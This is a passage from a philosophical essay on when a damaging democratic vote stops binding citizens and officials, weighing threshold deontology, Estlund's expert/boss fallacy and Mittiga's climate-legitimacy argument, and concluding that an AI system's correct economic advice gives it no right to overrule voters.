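This appeals to persistent minorities' lack of influence to explain why they are special, but the minimum outcome standard is about how well their interests fare. A group might lose every vote and still prosper under a generous majority, or win fairly often and stay poor. In the reply, Christiano says that every significant group must have some minimum of input, which seems more like a replacement for the outcome standard than a defence of it.

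Cerovac (2015), in *How the Principle of Public Equality Introduces Substance in Democratic Proceduralism*, argues that outcomes also matter elsewhere in Christiano's theory. For example, Christiano prefers representative to direct democracy, even though direct democracy may be more equal, because leaving legislation to representatives and experts makes everyone better off. He thinks this advantage is clear enough for the public to recognise.

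That claim is about which system to have, and it doesn't settle whether a particular vote binds. But it suggests counting only the outcome losses that everybody can see. A famine would count, but a forecast that a rejected policy would have raised income by 1 percent would not, even if it was correct.

Christiano thinks democratic authority is defeated "in toto" only when violations of basic rights, including the right to an economic minimum, are extremely severe, widespread and unavoidable. Unavoidability matters because, if a court could stop the violations, there would be a reason to give it that power and keep the rest of the system. Something similar should hold for bad outcomes. One ruinous vote might lose its authority while the traffic laws, the criminal law and the next election kept theirs. To argue that citizens are released from the whole system, one would have to show that it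 would go on producing disasters and that no smaller reform would prevent them.

### Who may decide instead

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows what should be done has the right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. Similarly, if one religion were true and knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, its followers would have a right to rule everyone who doubts it.

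Estlund made the same argument about economists in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He thinks economists also fail his test of reasonable acceptability, even though Caplan controlled for characteristics such as race, class and gender when comparing their opinions with the public's. Nobody can be sure that education doesn't come with other biases, so a reasonable citizen could still have doubts.

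Caplan, unpersuaded, replies in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that economists who block a tariff are stopping the majority from bossing consumers more than they are bossing the majority. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He suspects that requiring general acceptability is close to assuming that democracy is right. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agrees that majorities boss people and says he never meant to deny that there can be legitimate bosses.

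Caplan's point about tariffs is good when experts only remove a restriction, because consumers can then buy what they like. It is weaker when the experts' policy also imposes taxes and regulations, as most economic programmes do, because someone has to enforce them.

Neither of them was discussing votes that have lost their authority, but the same fallacy arises there. If citizens no longer have to obey a decision, it doesn't follow that they have to obey anyone else. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not release a prisoner whom a properly conducted trial has convicted, even if he thinks the verdict is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. If courts convicted people at random, it would be hard to see why he should heed their verdicts. He might then be right to release a prisoner, but he would not gain the authority to try the others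 himself or to make anyone else accept his verdicts.

Estlund allows that authority can arise without actual consent when refusing consent would be wrong. Suppose a friend who has often helped you needs help cleaning her garage. If it would be wrong to refuse to work under her direction, he thinks you have to follow her directions whether or not you agree to. One could extend this to disasters. During a famine it would probably be wrong to refuse to cooperate with the only agency able to distribute food, so the agency might gain some authority over how people share it. Because that authority would come from the famine, it would not let the agency set school curricula or stay in charge after the harvest. Estlund also notes that your duty to help would not permit your friend to use force, so the agency would need a further argument for coercing people.

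Christiano argues that even when a democracy persistently violates public equality, a non-democratic institution isn't necessarily preferable. There must be good reason to think that it would do much better. He cites statistical studies which suggest that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies do. He also doubts that a minority will be any safer if power passes from the majority to an even smaller group. The studies he cites are about rights, so anyone who wanted to hand economic policy to a non-democratic institution would need separate evidence about economic results.

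He applies the same demand to courts that can strike down laws. A court should reliably block laws that violate public equality and reliably let the others pass, and he isn't sure that American courts do both.

If real disasters are rare, letting the other votes pass is the harder part. Suppose 2 votes in every 100 cause losses above *T*, and a panel of experts can overrule voters in such cases. The panel catches both disastrous votes, but it also mistakes 5 percent of the other 98 for disasters. It will then overrule about seven votes, about five of them wrongly. The panel might still do more good than harm if the two disasters were large enough. But a citizen who heard that it had just overruled a vote would have reason to think the vote had probably been binding.

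### The rejected economic package

Suppose the voters in the invented democracy again reject the AI system's package, and this time their choice halves national income to 200 billion. The loss is twice the illustrative threshold of 100 billion.

An ordinary citizen has little to disobey. The voters rejected the package, which left the existing laws in place, and most of those laws have their own authority from earlier votes. If the package would have abolished a tariff on grain, someone might feel free to smuggle in cheap grain. She has a reasonable case if the tariff is helping to cause the disaster and people need the grain. Her case for not paying income tax is much weaker, because that might cut off what remains of public services.

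Officials could do more. If the loss outweighs the vote's authority without undercutting it, a finance minister might be justified in imposing the package by decree, but she would still owe the voters something. She should impose no more of the package than she needs to avoid the disaster, explain what she is doing, answer to the courts for it, and let the voters reconsider as soon as possible. If the fall in income has also undercut the vote's authority by pushing people below the economic minimum, she may have less of a duty to respect that decision, but she would still owe the citizens an equal say in everything else.

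But her decree would not automatically bind anyone. Citizens may no longer have a duty to respect the "no" and still have no duty to obey the minister. If many refuse to cooperate, the package will achieve less. Suppose resistance would limit national income under the decree to 280 billion. The best outcome she can bring about is then only 80 billion above what the voters chose. That is less than *T*, so the vote still binds her, even though the voters could have had 400 billion by voting differently.

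None of this gives the AI system a right to decide. The system was right about the package all along, but that answers Estlund's question no better after the vote than before. The minister could not give it a right to decide by announcing that she would follow its recommendations from now on. In the example, the system is assumed to be right about one package. A standing power to overrule voters would also cover next year's budget and every later decision on which voters disagreed with the system, and one correct recommendation is very little evidence that it would be right about those.

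## Is every threshold arbitrary?

The threshold of 100 billion in the invented democracy is only an illustration, and it would be hard to defend against someone who preferred 90 billion or 120 billion. Threshold deontologists have the same problem when they set a threshold in lives. Anyone who thinks an interrogator may torture an innocent person to save a thousand people has to explain why nine hundred would not be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the main theoretical difficulty for their view.

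Other people call thresholds arbitrary for different reasons. Some could accept an unexplained number but find it absurd that a tiny difference in loss should completely change anyone's duties. Others worry about how people will behave when they are close to a threshold and want to be on the other side of it.

### A number without a reason

Anthony Ellis made the complaint about the number in a 1992 article that Cook discusses at length. In his example, terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless you kill somebody. Ellis calls murdering one person to save one "Act 1", murdering one to save two "Act 2", and so on up to "Act 400". A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 would be wrong and Act 400 right, so the murder must become right at some number in between. Ellis asks why it becomes right at that number and not at a slightly lower or higher one.

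He thinks there can be no answer, because the two sides of the comparison have no common measure. To a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whereas saving lives is a goal. The democratic case looks similar. The duty to comply comes from treating fellow citizens as equals, while national income is a goal, and nobody has a way to measure one against the other.

This seems to show less than Ellis wants. People often make confident comparisons without an exchange rate. Someone on her way to meet a friend for coffee knows that she should stop for a serious accident, even if she can't say how minor an accident would have to be before she should walk on. Similarly, one can be sure that preventing a famine matters more than respecting a vote, and that an extra 1 percent of income does not. The missing exchange rate explains why nobody is sure about a wide range of cases in between, but it doesn't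 cast doubt on the clear cases.

The size of the jump at the threshold is a separate problem. If *T* is 100 billion, a loss of 99.9 billion leaves the vote binding and a loss of 100.1 billion releases everyone from it. The two losses differ by 200 million, or 20 per citizen. Even if there were an excellent reason for choosing 100 billion, it would be odd for a difference of 20 per citizen to settle whether a finance minister may overrule ten million people.

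### Acts near the line

Alexander invented several cases to show what can happen close to a threshold. As Cook reports them, they all assume that the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. In one, a terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages. He would talk if the police tortured his innocent mother, but they may not, because only 99 lives are at stake. So they lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. Now that 100 people are in danger, the police may torture the mother. The terrorist talks, and everyone survives. The man in the wheelchair may even have benefited, since the blast could have injured him where he was before.

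An official could do much the same to a whole country. Suppose the voters have rejected the economic package and the loss is heading for 95 billion this year. The finance minister could bring it down to 85 billion with an administrative fix well within her ordinary powers, but she doesn't. By the summer the expected loss has reached 101 billion, so the vote no longer binds her, and she imposes the package in time to hold the year's loss to 50 billion. The country loses 35 billion less than it would have if she had done her job, so the citizens, like the man in the wheelchair, are better off because an official put them in more danger.

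Inflating the estimate is even easier. Nobody can observe *L*, because *B* is a forecast of what would have happened under a policy that the country didn't adopt. If honest forecasts of the loss range from 85 billion to 110 billion, an official who wants to override the vote can pick one that exceeds the threshold.

Cook replies that luring the man was wrong because it used him as a means to a torture. In his view, saving a hundred lives is enough to justify one violation but not both the luring and the torture, though saving a million might justify both. He also agrees with Alexander that people can't help meet a threshold by volunteering to stand near a bomb.

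Applied to politics, this reply would mean counting only the loss that a decision would cause if officials carried it out in good faith. The loss in the minister's case would then be 85 billion, so she would still have to comply. But the rest of the loss is just as real to the people who suffer it, and if they are going hungry, it would be strange to leave them hungry because the minister was dishonest. It might be better to count the whole loss but let her successor or a court act on it instead of her. Forecasts need a different remedy, such as assigning the estimates to people who have no power to override votes.

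In a stranger case, 100 lives are at stake and the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister, without knowing whether torturing one would have been enough. The threshold permits torturing only one of them, so the police have wronged somebody, but it is hard to say which sibling. Cook thinks the wrong is impersonal and attaches to neither. This answer suits democracy badly, because a complaint about an overridden vote belongs to the people who cast it. Suppose two provinces have each voted down the package, imposing it on either would prevent the disaster, and the minister imposes it on both. It seems more natural to say that both provinces have a complaint, because the minister could have spared one of them and gave neither a fair chance of being spared.

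### How to reason past the threshold

It is also unclear how far an official may go once a loss has passed the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possibilities. The official could do a straightforward consequentialist calculation about each further step, or give extra weight to what she does herself.

In another of the hostage cases, a terrorist has planted bombs in several places, endangering 100 hostages in all. The police torture his mother until he reveals where one of the hostages is. Only 99 people are now in danger, one short of the threshold for justifying torture, so it seems the police must stop. But then they have tortured someone to save a single person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid.

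Cook thinks the police should carry on with the torture. They were justified in starting because they could save all 100 hostages, and this justification lasts until the last one is safe. He accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty, the torture was never permissible. It would be more plausible to judge the police by what they had good reason to expect when they began.

For the finance minister, stopping is probably right. Suppose the loss is 200 billion and each of the package's five reforms would recover 40 billion. After she has imposed three, the loss is down to 80 billion. If she reasons like Cook's police, she imposes the other two as well. If she checks the threshold at each step, she stops, because a loss of 80 billion would not have released her from the vote. With hostages, stopping seems monstrous, since the last hostage has the same claim to rescue as the first.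 But voters are entitled to choose a loss of 80 billion, and the minister can ask them about the other two reforms at the next election.

This does give officials a reason to bundle reforms. If the minister could present the five reforms as a package that works only as a whole, she would have to choose between a loss of 200 billion and no loss, and could impose all five. Someone should probably check her claim that the reforms can't work separately.

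### Vague lines

A common reply to the arbitrariness objection is that thresholds are vague. A million grains of sand can be a heap and one grain is not, even though nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Likewise, a loss of 200 billion plainly releases citizens from a vote and a loss of 4 billion plainly doesn't, and it may not matter that the cases in between are unclear.

Christiano makes this reply about a different threshold, the degree of some mental capacity that gives a being the moral status of a person. He accepts that the threshold may be so vague that we don't know exactly when we have crossed it. The paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* quotes him and makes two objections.

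One objection is that a vague zone has edges too. If losses between 60 billion and 140 billion are unclear cases, someone has to explain why 60 billion is unclear and 59.9 billion is not. This demand is probably too strict. The edges of the zone may also be vague, and if that made the threshold unusable, nobody could use words such as "heap", "tall" or "famine" either.

The other objection is that vagueness matters when the stakes are high. It does no harm when a parent tells a child to play outside until it gets dark, but a great deal depends on whether a being has moral status, and any decision about a case in the vague zone will lack a sufficient justification. The same applies to votes. If it is unclear whether a loss of 90 billion entitles an official to overrule an electorate, neither overruling the electorate nor deferring to it will be sufficiently justified.

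Cook tries to make use of the unclear zone by treating a threshold as a range within which either choice is permissible. In Ellis's example, one might have to refrain from murder below Act 50, be free to choose either way from Act 50 to Act 100, and have to commit the murder beyond that. This approach suits democratic authority less well than it suits one person facing a terrible decision, because citizens need to act on the same decision. Between 60 billion and 140 billion, half of them might comply while the other half did not. Officials would also have the most discretion in the cases that people dispute most.

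Cook would find the ends of the range by averaging people's considered moral judgments within each culture. He quotes Alexander's objection that even if almost everyone agreed on a threshold of 56, we would still need a deeper explanation of why their agreement should count. Ellis thinks universal agreement on 50 would be "an utterly bizarre mystery", and adds that a person must be able to question her own group's morality. Cook answers that threshold deontology is a theory of common sense that starts from people's intuitions, and that the group can revise its thresholds as people reflect and argue.

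It is hard to believe that an average of people's judgments could determine when murder is right. Averaging is a more promising way to set the threshold for democratic authority, since what citizens owe each other depends partly on what they can expect from each other. But the judgments would come from the electorate, and citizens who gave them after a vote had gone badly would be judging their own case.

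### Where two obligations cross

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, answers the charge, which he attributes to Alexander, that thresholds are foreign to deontology and added only to avoid counterexamples. He thinks we should start with everyday cases in which a constraint holds. Once we understand why the obligation not to torture outweighs the case for saving two people, it should be easier to see why it doesn't outweigh the case for saving a million. In both cases, the more stringent obligation takes priority. Nobody has to stipulate the threshold, because it is the point at which the obligation to prevent a disaster becomes more stringent than the obligation not to torture. In politics, it would be the point at which the obligation to prevent the loss became more stringent than the obligation to respect the vote.

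This would answer Ellis if we could measure stringency. Moore says that the measure must not beg the question, so we can't define the more stringent obligation as the one that prevails. We could instead ask how much a person must be willing to give up to meet an obligation, or what she owes to others after breaking it. These tests would at least rank obligations roughly. Most people would accept a slightly lower income to respect a vote, but few would let their children starve for it. However, the tests probably couldn't distinguish a loss of 90 billion from a loss of 110 billion.

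### A reason for the level

In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) discusses theories of who should get what, many of which say that everyone should have enough of something. He says a complete defence of a threshold in such a theory has to give its level, explain why reaching it is valuable, and say how to distribute benefits above and below it.

Sometimes the reason for having a threshold also fixes its level. If justice requires that people be well nourished, the threshold is the amount of food they need to be well nourished, and someone who has that much has no further claim of this kind. Where people dispute the exact level, Timmer thinks they can often do without it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed a precise threshold to see that many people lacked food, housing and healthcare.

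A threshold of 100 billion in lost income does poorly by this standard. Nothing happens to anyone at 100 billion that doesn't also happen at 99 billion. If the threshold were meant to keep people from going hungry, we could derive its level from the facts about hunger. But if a loss merely makes people less well off, we can at most justify distinguishing small losses from enormous ones. Timmer rightly points out that a good reason to distinguish two ranges is also a reason to believe in a threshold between them, but a minister facing a loss of 95 billion still needs to know which range she is in.

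One could also restrict which losses count. Samantha Brennan, whose 1995 account Cook criticises, thinks a right gives way only if everyone who benefits has at least some minimum at stake and someone has as much at stake as the right-holder. No number of minor headaches could then justify a murder. Cook objects that this creates new jumps. Brennan's rule forbids removing one person's arm to save a million other people from each losing a thumb, but if removing it would also save someone else's arm, the million thumbs count.

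Her idea still has some appeal when applied to votes. In a country of a billion people, a total loss of 100 billion is only 100 per person, and it seems wrong that such small losses could together release citizens from a fair decision. But the minimum loss per person would also have to be set at some level.

### How big should the jump be?

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that we can't justify the exact level of a threshold but can't do without thresholds either, so they ought to matter less. Two beings just on either side of a threshold should differ only moderately in moral status, and any large difference should come mainly from how far beings are from the threshold.

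Applied to democracy, this suggests giving officials more power as the loss grows. A loss just above 100 billion might entitle the minister only to delay the result and hold a second vote. At 150 billion she might be able to take temporary measures, and at 200 billion to impose the parts of the package she needs. The exact location of each line would matter less, because crossing it would add less to her powers. A taxpayer has less room to respond by degrees, although she could pay in full and refuse to help the policy in any other way.

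It is possible to soften the jump without moving the line at all. Suppose that the duty to comply has a weight of 100, measured in billions of lost income, and that the minister should override the vote when the case against complying weighs more than this. There are at least three ways in which losses might count:

- On a step, they count for nothing until they reach 100 billion, and then they count in full.
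- On a kink, they count for nothing up to 50 billion, and every billion after that counts double.
- On a smooth trade-off, every billion counts as one from the start.

| Loss (billions) | Weight on a step | Weight on a kink | Weight on a smooth trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 80 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 99 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| 101 | 101 | 102 | 101 |
| 200 | 200 | 300 | 200 |

The step corresponds to Moore's dam. The kink resembles what the philosopher Liam Shields calls a "shift", which Timmer discusses. In a shift, the rate at which our reasons gain or lose weight changes at the threshold, but their weight need not jump.

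On all three, the minister should comply in the first three rows and override in the last two. They differ in how much a mistake matters. If she overrides the vote at 99 billion, the size of her mistake is 1 on the smooth trade-off, 2 on the kink and 100 on the step. If she complies at 101 billion, it is only 1 or 2 on any of them.

This makes a big difference to someone who doesn't know the exact loss. Suppose the minister is sure that it is either 99 billion or 101 billion, and let *p* be the probability that it is 101 billion. On the step, she should override only if

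*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 100

which means that *p* has to be above 100/101, or about 99 percent. On the kink or the smooth trade-off, anything above 50 percent is enough. So for an official who has to rely on estimates, a step is much more demanding than its number suggests. This fits a remark of Nagel's, quoted by Cook, that one should keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

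The kink seems the best of the three views for a defender of democratic authority. It avoids the step's sudden jump, and on it a loss of 4 billion gives citizens no reason to disobey, whereas on the smooth trade-off it gives them a weak one. Someone still has to justify starting the kink at 50 billion, but losses just past that point have very little weight, so an error of a few billion would rarely change what anyone should do. People would still be tempted to inflate estimates, because on all three views an extra 2 billion can change the verdict. Graduated powers would reduce that temptation more, since a small exaggeration would bring only a small increase in power.

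### Is this just weighing?

Defenders of thresholds face a dilemma. If they say the threshold falls where bad outcomes outweigh the constraint, they have explained its location, but their view begins to look like ordinary weighing of reasons. If they reject that explanation, its location remains unexplained.

Saul Smilansky argued for the first half of the dilemma in a 2003 article that Cook quotes. He thinks that people who accept thresholds are really pluralists, who care about both constraints and consequences and sometimes let one prevail, sometimes the other. If the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city is to punish an innocent person, it may be right to punish her, but Smilansky doesn't think anyone can do so as a deontologist.

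Cook replies that constraints matter far more in the theory than consequences do. Nagel's suggestion that it would take fifty deaths to justify killing one innocent person implies a ratio of about 50 to 1. Cook concedes that a theory with low thresholds might well be a kind of pluralism. His reply is incomplete, because a theory that gives constraints a very heavy weight still weighs them against consequences. His better reply is that consequences don't count at all below the threshold. This structural difference from pluralism can change what someone should do.

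Suppose a tax official has to carry out a vote that costs the country 60 billion, and doing so would also break a serious promise to her family, which has a weight of 50. On the smooth trade-off, her reasons to refuse add up to 110, which is more than the duty to comply. On the kink they add up to 70, and on the step only 50, because the loss counts for nothing. She should refuse on the smooth trade-off and comply on the other two, although all three have the same threshold.

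A result from Amartya Sen's work suggests that even differences of this kind may not be fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, with a "perhaps", that a sliding-scale threshold can be shown to give the same verdicts as a consequentialism in which agents attach extra weight to their own acts. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save more than *k* others. A consequentialist who counts a killing of her own as equal to *k* deaths will reach the same verdict. If *n* people will die unless she kills, she weighs *k* deaths against *n* and kills only when *n* > *k*. Similarly, a minister who counts overriding a vote as a loss of 100 billion will override it only when *L* is larger than 100 billion.

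Theories that give the same verdicts can still differ about what people owe each other. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares a rich entrepreneur, who saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity, with Janik, who has to kill an innocent bystander to save 10,001. Each saves 10,000 people on balance. The entrepreneur can be simply proud of what she did, but we would worry about Janik if he felt the same way. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse", the philosopher Stephen de Wijze's term for remorse about something that one was right to do. This remorse shows that the constraint still applied to Janik when he was right to break it. She allows that consequentialists might accept this too, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

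Johnson's more ambitious argument is about where thresholds come from. She thinks that if we weighed the bystander's dignity against other people's welfare, someone who refused to murder one person to save two should feel something like tragic-remorse about the two, which seems wrong. She instead derives the threshold from dignity alone. The people Janik could save also have dignity, and if no number of them could ever change his decision, he wouldn't really be taking them into account. But because doing harm is worse than allowing it, a great many people have to be at stake before he may kill.

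This argument applies fairly well to democracy. Citizens have a duty to comply with votes because they should treat each other as equals, and the people whom a disastrous vote would leave hungry are equals too. If nothing that happened to them could ever affect whether a vote was binding, it would be hard to claim that their interests counted. So public equality itself gives its believers a reason to accept some threshold, apart from the need to escape a counterexample. The argument doesn't show where the threshold lies, and Johnson leaves that question to other work.

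The threshold view would also lose less by turning into a weighing view than its counterpart in the ethics of torture would. Viehoff already accepts that the quality of decisions can outweigh equal control. If an equal say simply had a very large value *V*, citizens would still have to comply with almost every fair vote. The threshold view would give up only the claim that small losses are no reason at all to disobey.

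### A rule for millions of people

A threshold on democratic authority has to work for millions of people who disagree about how large the loss is, whereas an interrogator deciding where the line falls can consult her own conscience. Suppose a vote costs the invented democracy 90 billion, and each of its 10 million citizens makes an honest estimate of the loss. The estimates are normally distributed around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 20 billion. If *T* is 100 billion, about 31 percent of citizens, or 3.1 million people, will wrongly conclude that they no longer have to comply. If *T* is 150 billion, only about 13,500 will. Real estimates would probably be less accurate, because people who lost the vote have a motive to overestimate the damage.

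The appeal to vagueness is not much use here, since it leaves all 3.1 million people free to draw the line where they like. Moore's appeal to stringency has a similar problem. A citizen who refuses to comply can sincerely claim that her obligation to prevent the loss was more stringent, and her neighbours have no way to check.

If judges did the weighing, fewer people would have to do it, but the judges might do it arbitrarily. In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Spector examines constitutional courts that ask whether a limit on a right is proportionate to what it achieves. He rejects the criticism that such courts ignore rights and just maximise the interests of society. He treats balancing and thresholds as separate structures, both of which are matters of degree and can take rights seriously. But he thinks that in practice proportionality resembles utilitarian balancing,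 because it requires judges to rely on intuition and so lets them be arbitrary. He would prefer courts to work out priority rules through moral deliberation and then commit to them. A judge who weighs by intuition may make a new arbitrary choice in every case, whereas a legislature that writes down a number makes only one, and makes it in public.

The voting age is a familiar model for a written numerical threshold. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young to vote and that 30 is too long to wait, and we can narrow the range further, perhaps to between 16 and 21. Within that range, a country just has to choose an age. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also uses this example, but rejects conventions as a basis for moral status because they could uphold prejudices about which beings matter.

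It is more reasonable to let a convention settle when a vote stops binding, because citizens need a common threshold more than they need any particular one, as with a speed limit of 55. Suppose that after a long debate hardly anyone in the invented democracy would put the threshold below 60 billion or above 140 billion, and the constitution sets it at 100 billion. A citizen who would have preferred 80 billion has a good reason to comply when a vote costs 90 billion, since other people have also given up their preferred numbers.

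The convention would have to be in place before the vote, so that nobody could choose the number to suit the case. It would also have to specify who estimates the loss and what happens when the loss reaches the threshold, such as a second vote. It could settle the matter only within the range that the debate had left open. If a vote caused a famine and the official estimate of the loss was 95 billion, hardly anyone would think they had to comply because the loss was below the number in the constitution.

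## Do forgone gains count, or only disasters?

A constitution that released citizens from any vote costing 100 billion would also have to define what counts as a cost. In one version of the vote on the AI system's package, rejecting the package halves national income from 400 billion to 200 billion. In a second version, rejecting it leaves income at 400 billion, but the package would have raised it to 600 billion. The outcome loss *L* is 200 billion in both cases, so by the formula neither vote binds. Many people would accept that result for the first vote but find it absurd for the second, which leaves everyone as comfortable as they were the year before.

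In Alexander's summary of Moore, good consequences count "especially" when they avert something horrible, which fits this reaction. But "especially" leaves open whether making comfortable people richer counts for less or for nothing.

Ordinary economic assumptions are enough to make a forgone gain count for less than a loss of the same size. Suppose every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. A citizen whose income falls from 40,000 to 20,000 then loses that amount of well-being, while one who misses a rise from 40,000 to 60,000 forgoes only 0.58 of it (the base-2 logarithm of 1.5). The fall is about 1.7 times as bad. But on the same assumption, turning down a doubling of income is as bad as halving it, so the view that comfortable voters may turn down any amount of wealth needs another argument.

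People may have a duty not to make the world worse but no matching duty to make it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions consequentialists who have held this view, and says it is unclear how they could justify it consistently. Deontologists could justify it more easily, but it gives strange results in politics. If voters in a country with an average income of 1,500 reject a policy that would have raised it to 2,250 and stopped children dying from dirty water, they have made nothing worse. Voters in a very rich country who bring their average income down from 120,000 to 100,000 have made things worse, but nobody would call it a disaster. If only one of these votes could lose its authority, it should surely be the poor country's, because what people lack seems to matter more than whether they used to have it.

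A better argument for ignoring forgone gains starts from individual choice. Someone who turns down a well-paid job to see more of her friends hasn't given anyone a reason to make her decisions for her. Voters may similarly prefer short working hours or quiet towns to a higher income. A good measure of *L* would already include some of the value of these things, but even if the choice is a mistake all things considered, a right to self-government should probably cover it. The argument is weaker when the money would have met somebody's needs. An extra 200 billion could pay for a great deal of cancer treatment, so forgoing it can be a disaster for some citizens.

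### Safety before democracy

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, gives the clearest argument for counting only threats to safety. He distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has "foundational legitimacy" if it meets its citizens' essential safety needs, including reliable access to food, water and shelter, protection from invasion, and prevention of avoidable catastrophes. It has "contingent legitimacy" if it uses its power in ways that are acceptable to the people under it. Most people today think acceptable use of power requires democracy and individual rights.

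Mittiga calls the second level contingent because standards of acceptability change. Rulers once needed the right ancestors or religion. People also disagree about which standards matter most, and even liberal democracies relax them in emergencies. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus during the American Civil War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic democratic governments delayed elections and restricted movement, often without losing legitimacy in most people's eyes. He thinks the need for safety doesn't vary in this way.

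In normal times the two levels don't conflict. When they do, Mittiga puts safety first, because one has to live in order to live well, and there can be "no democracy of desolation". He allows departures from democracy and rights only if they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires. A government also can't appeal to a threat it is creating itself. His example is Chile in 2019, where he thinks the government's violent response to protests was the real source of the danger.

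He then argues that climate change is, or may soon become, grave enough to create such a conflict. On his view, governments that fail to act adequately on it are illegitimate, however democratic they are. If democratic procedures prevent adequate action, a government might justifiably set up institutions that can overturn referendums against carbon taxes. Mittiga presents this as a warning about what will happen if countries let the danger grow, and denies that he is endorsing authoritarianism. He also says that good climate policy alone can't make a fully authoritarian government legitimate.

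On this account, the voters who turn down 600 billion do not endanger their government's legitimacy, as long as everyone is still safe. However, Mittiga explicitly leaves open how legitimacy relates to the duty to obey. His argument supports a threshold view only if we add that citizens need not comply with a decision that prevents their government from keeping them safe. This addition seems plausible for a vote to close every food depot during a famine.

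Some forgone gains could also count under his standard. He thinks a government must remain able to protect people and, on a stricter reading, to respond to threats that nobody has identified yet. Rich countries can build more sea walls and hospitals than poor ones. If any reduction in a country's ability to meet unknown threats counted as a failure of safety, turning down economic growth would count too, and the restriction to disasters would exclude very little. The standard needs to require only some minimum ability to cope.

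The argument for priority may also cover fewer cases than Mittiga wants. Nobody can run a democracy in a society that has collapsed, but a policy can kill thousands of people while parliament and the courts keep working normally. Those deaths don't threaten "living" if the word refers to the survival of political life. If it refers to each person's survival, then nearly every policy threatens somebody's.

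### Which risks are acceptable?

Brinkmann (2025) makes a similar point in a review of Mittiga's later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*. The book defines political catastrophe mainly as extreme scarcity, in which people can meet their basic needs only by preventing others from meeting theirs. Brinkmann finds it plausible that ordinary morality stops applying in that situation, but he thinks the argument depends mostly on the severity of the threat. A patient whose doctor predicts a horrible death unless she changes her habits should obviously change them. If the doctor predicts only a significantly worse quality of life, she has more to weigh up, and some risks may be worth taking.

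By this definition, even the vote that halves income in the invented democracy probably isn't a catastrophe. An average income of 20,000 is much worse than 40,000, but most people can still eat. A threshold for such losses would need the weighing that Brinkmann says Mittiga hasn't supplied.

Brinkmann also doubts that the two levels of legitimacy can stay separate. Every society has some crime, disorder and danger, and how much to accept is a political question. He thinks this question belongs with contingent legitimacy, where citizens' views about acceptability matter. A country may reasonably decide not to search every house for weapons, even if doing so would prevent more deaths.

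This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define "safe" first and leave the rest to voters. But taken to its limit, it would abolish the threshold, because if voting for a risk were enough to make it acceptable, no vote could be too dangerous to bind. It would be better to let citizens settle how much risk to run in general, and then ask whether a particular vote goes far beyond that. The objection is also much stronger when the people who accept a risk are the ones who will bear it, since a healthy majority can't make an insulin shortage acceptable to diabetics by voting for it.

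Another of Brinkmann's objections concerns governments that want to protect their citizens but can't. Bangladesh did little to cause climate change and may lack the power to shield its people from it, so Mittiga's formula seems to make its government illegitimate. *L* avoids this result because it counts only losses that some feasible policy would have prevented.

### Slow disasters

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argue that the case for authoritarian climate government is confused, and that democracies handle climate change better than authoritarian states. They disagree with Mittiga partly about whether a slow disaster can be an emergency. In their view, emergencies are urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary. They think climate change is urgent and dangerous but neither sudden nor temporary, so "there is time to make laws".

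Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century. Countries could prevent most of the harm by acting at once and continuing for decades. He thinks this would obviously be an emergency, even though the danger isn't sudden and the response wouldn't be brief.

The asteroid case shows that a slow loss can still be large enough to matter. Lazar and Wallace could accept this, and in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025) they insist that they take the climate threat extremely seriously. But speed still matters, because if voters have ten years to change their minds, an official has less excuse for overruling them this year, unless waiting would make the harm irreversible, as it might with the asteroid.

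Mittiga also cites an economic study by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, who compare the losses from climate change to living in the Great Depression forever. They measure those losses against a world that doesn't warm, so people in the warmer world could be much poorer than they might have been and still richer than their grandparents. American output per head at the bottom of the Depression was higher than in the 1880s. The Depression was a disaster because millions of people lost their jobs, savings and farms and had little to fall back on. A permanent loss of the same size might be a similar catastrophe or a very large forgone gain, depending on what happens to the poorest people.

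### One death and a million headaches

The losses discussed so far have been large for somebody. It is less clear whether small losses to everybody can add up to a catastrophe.

Suppose you can either save a stranger's life or cure a million people of a mild headache. If harms add up, some number of headaches must be worse than a death, which many people find impossible to believe. One alternative is to compare people's claims in pairs. The stranger has more at stake than any one person with a headache, so you should save her however many of them there are. But under strict pairwise comparison, you should also save her instead of preventing a million people from being paralysed, since none of them would lose as much as she would.

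"Limited aggregation" is a compromise on which smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough compared with it. For example, many cases of paralysis can together outweigh a death, but even billions of headaches can't.

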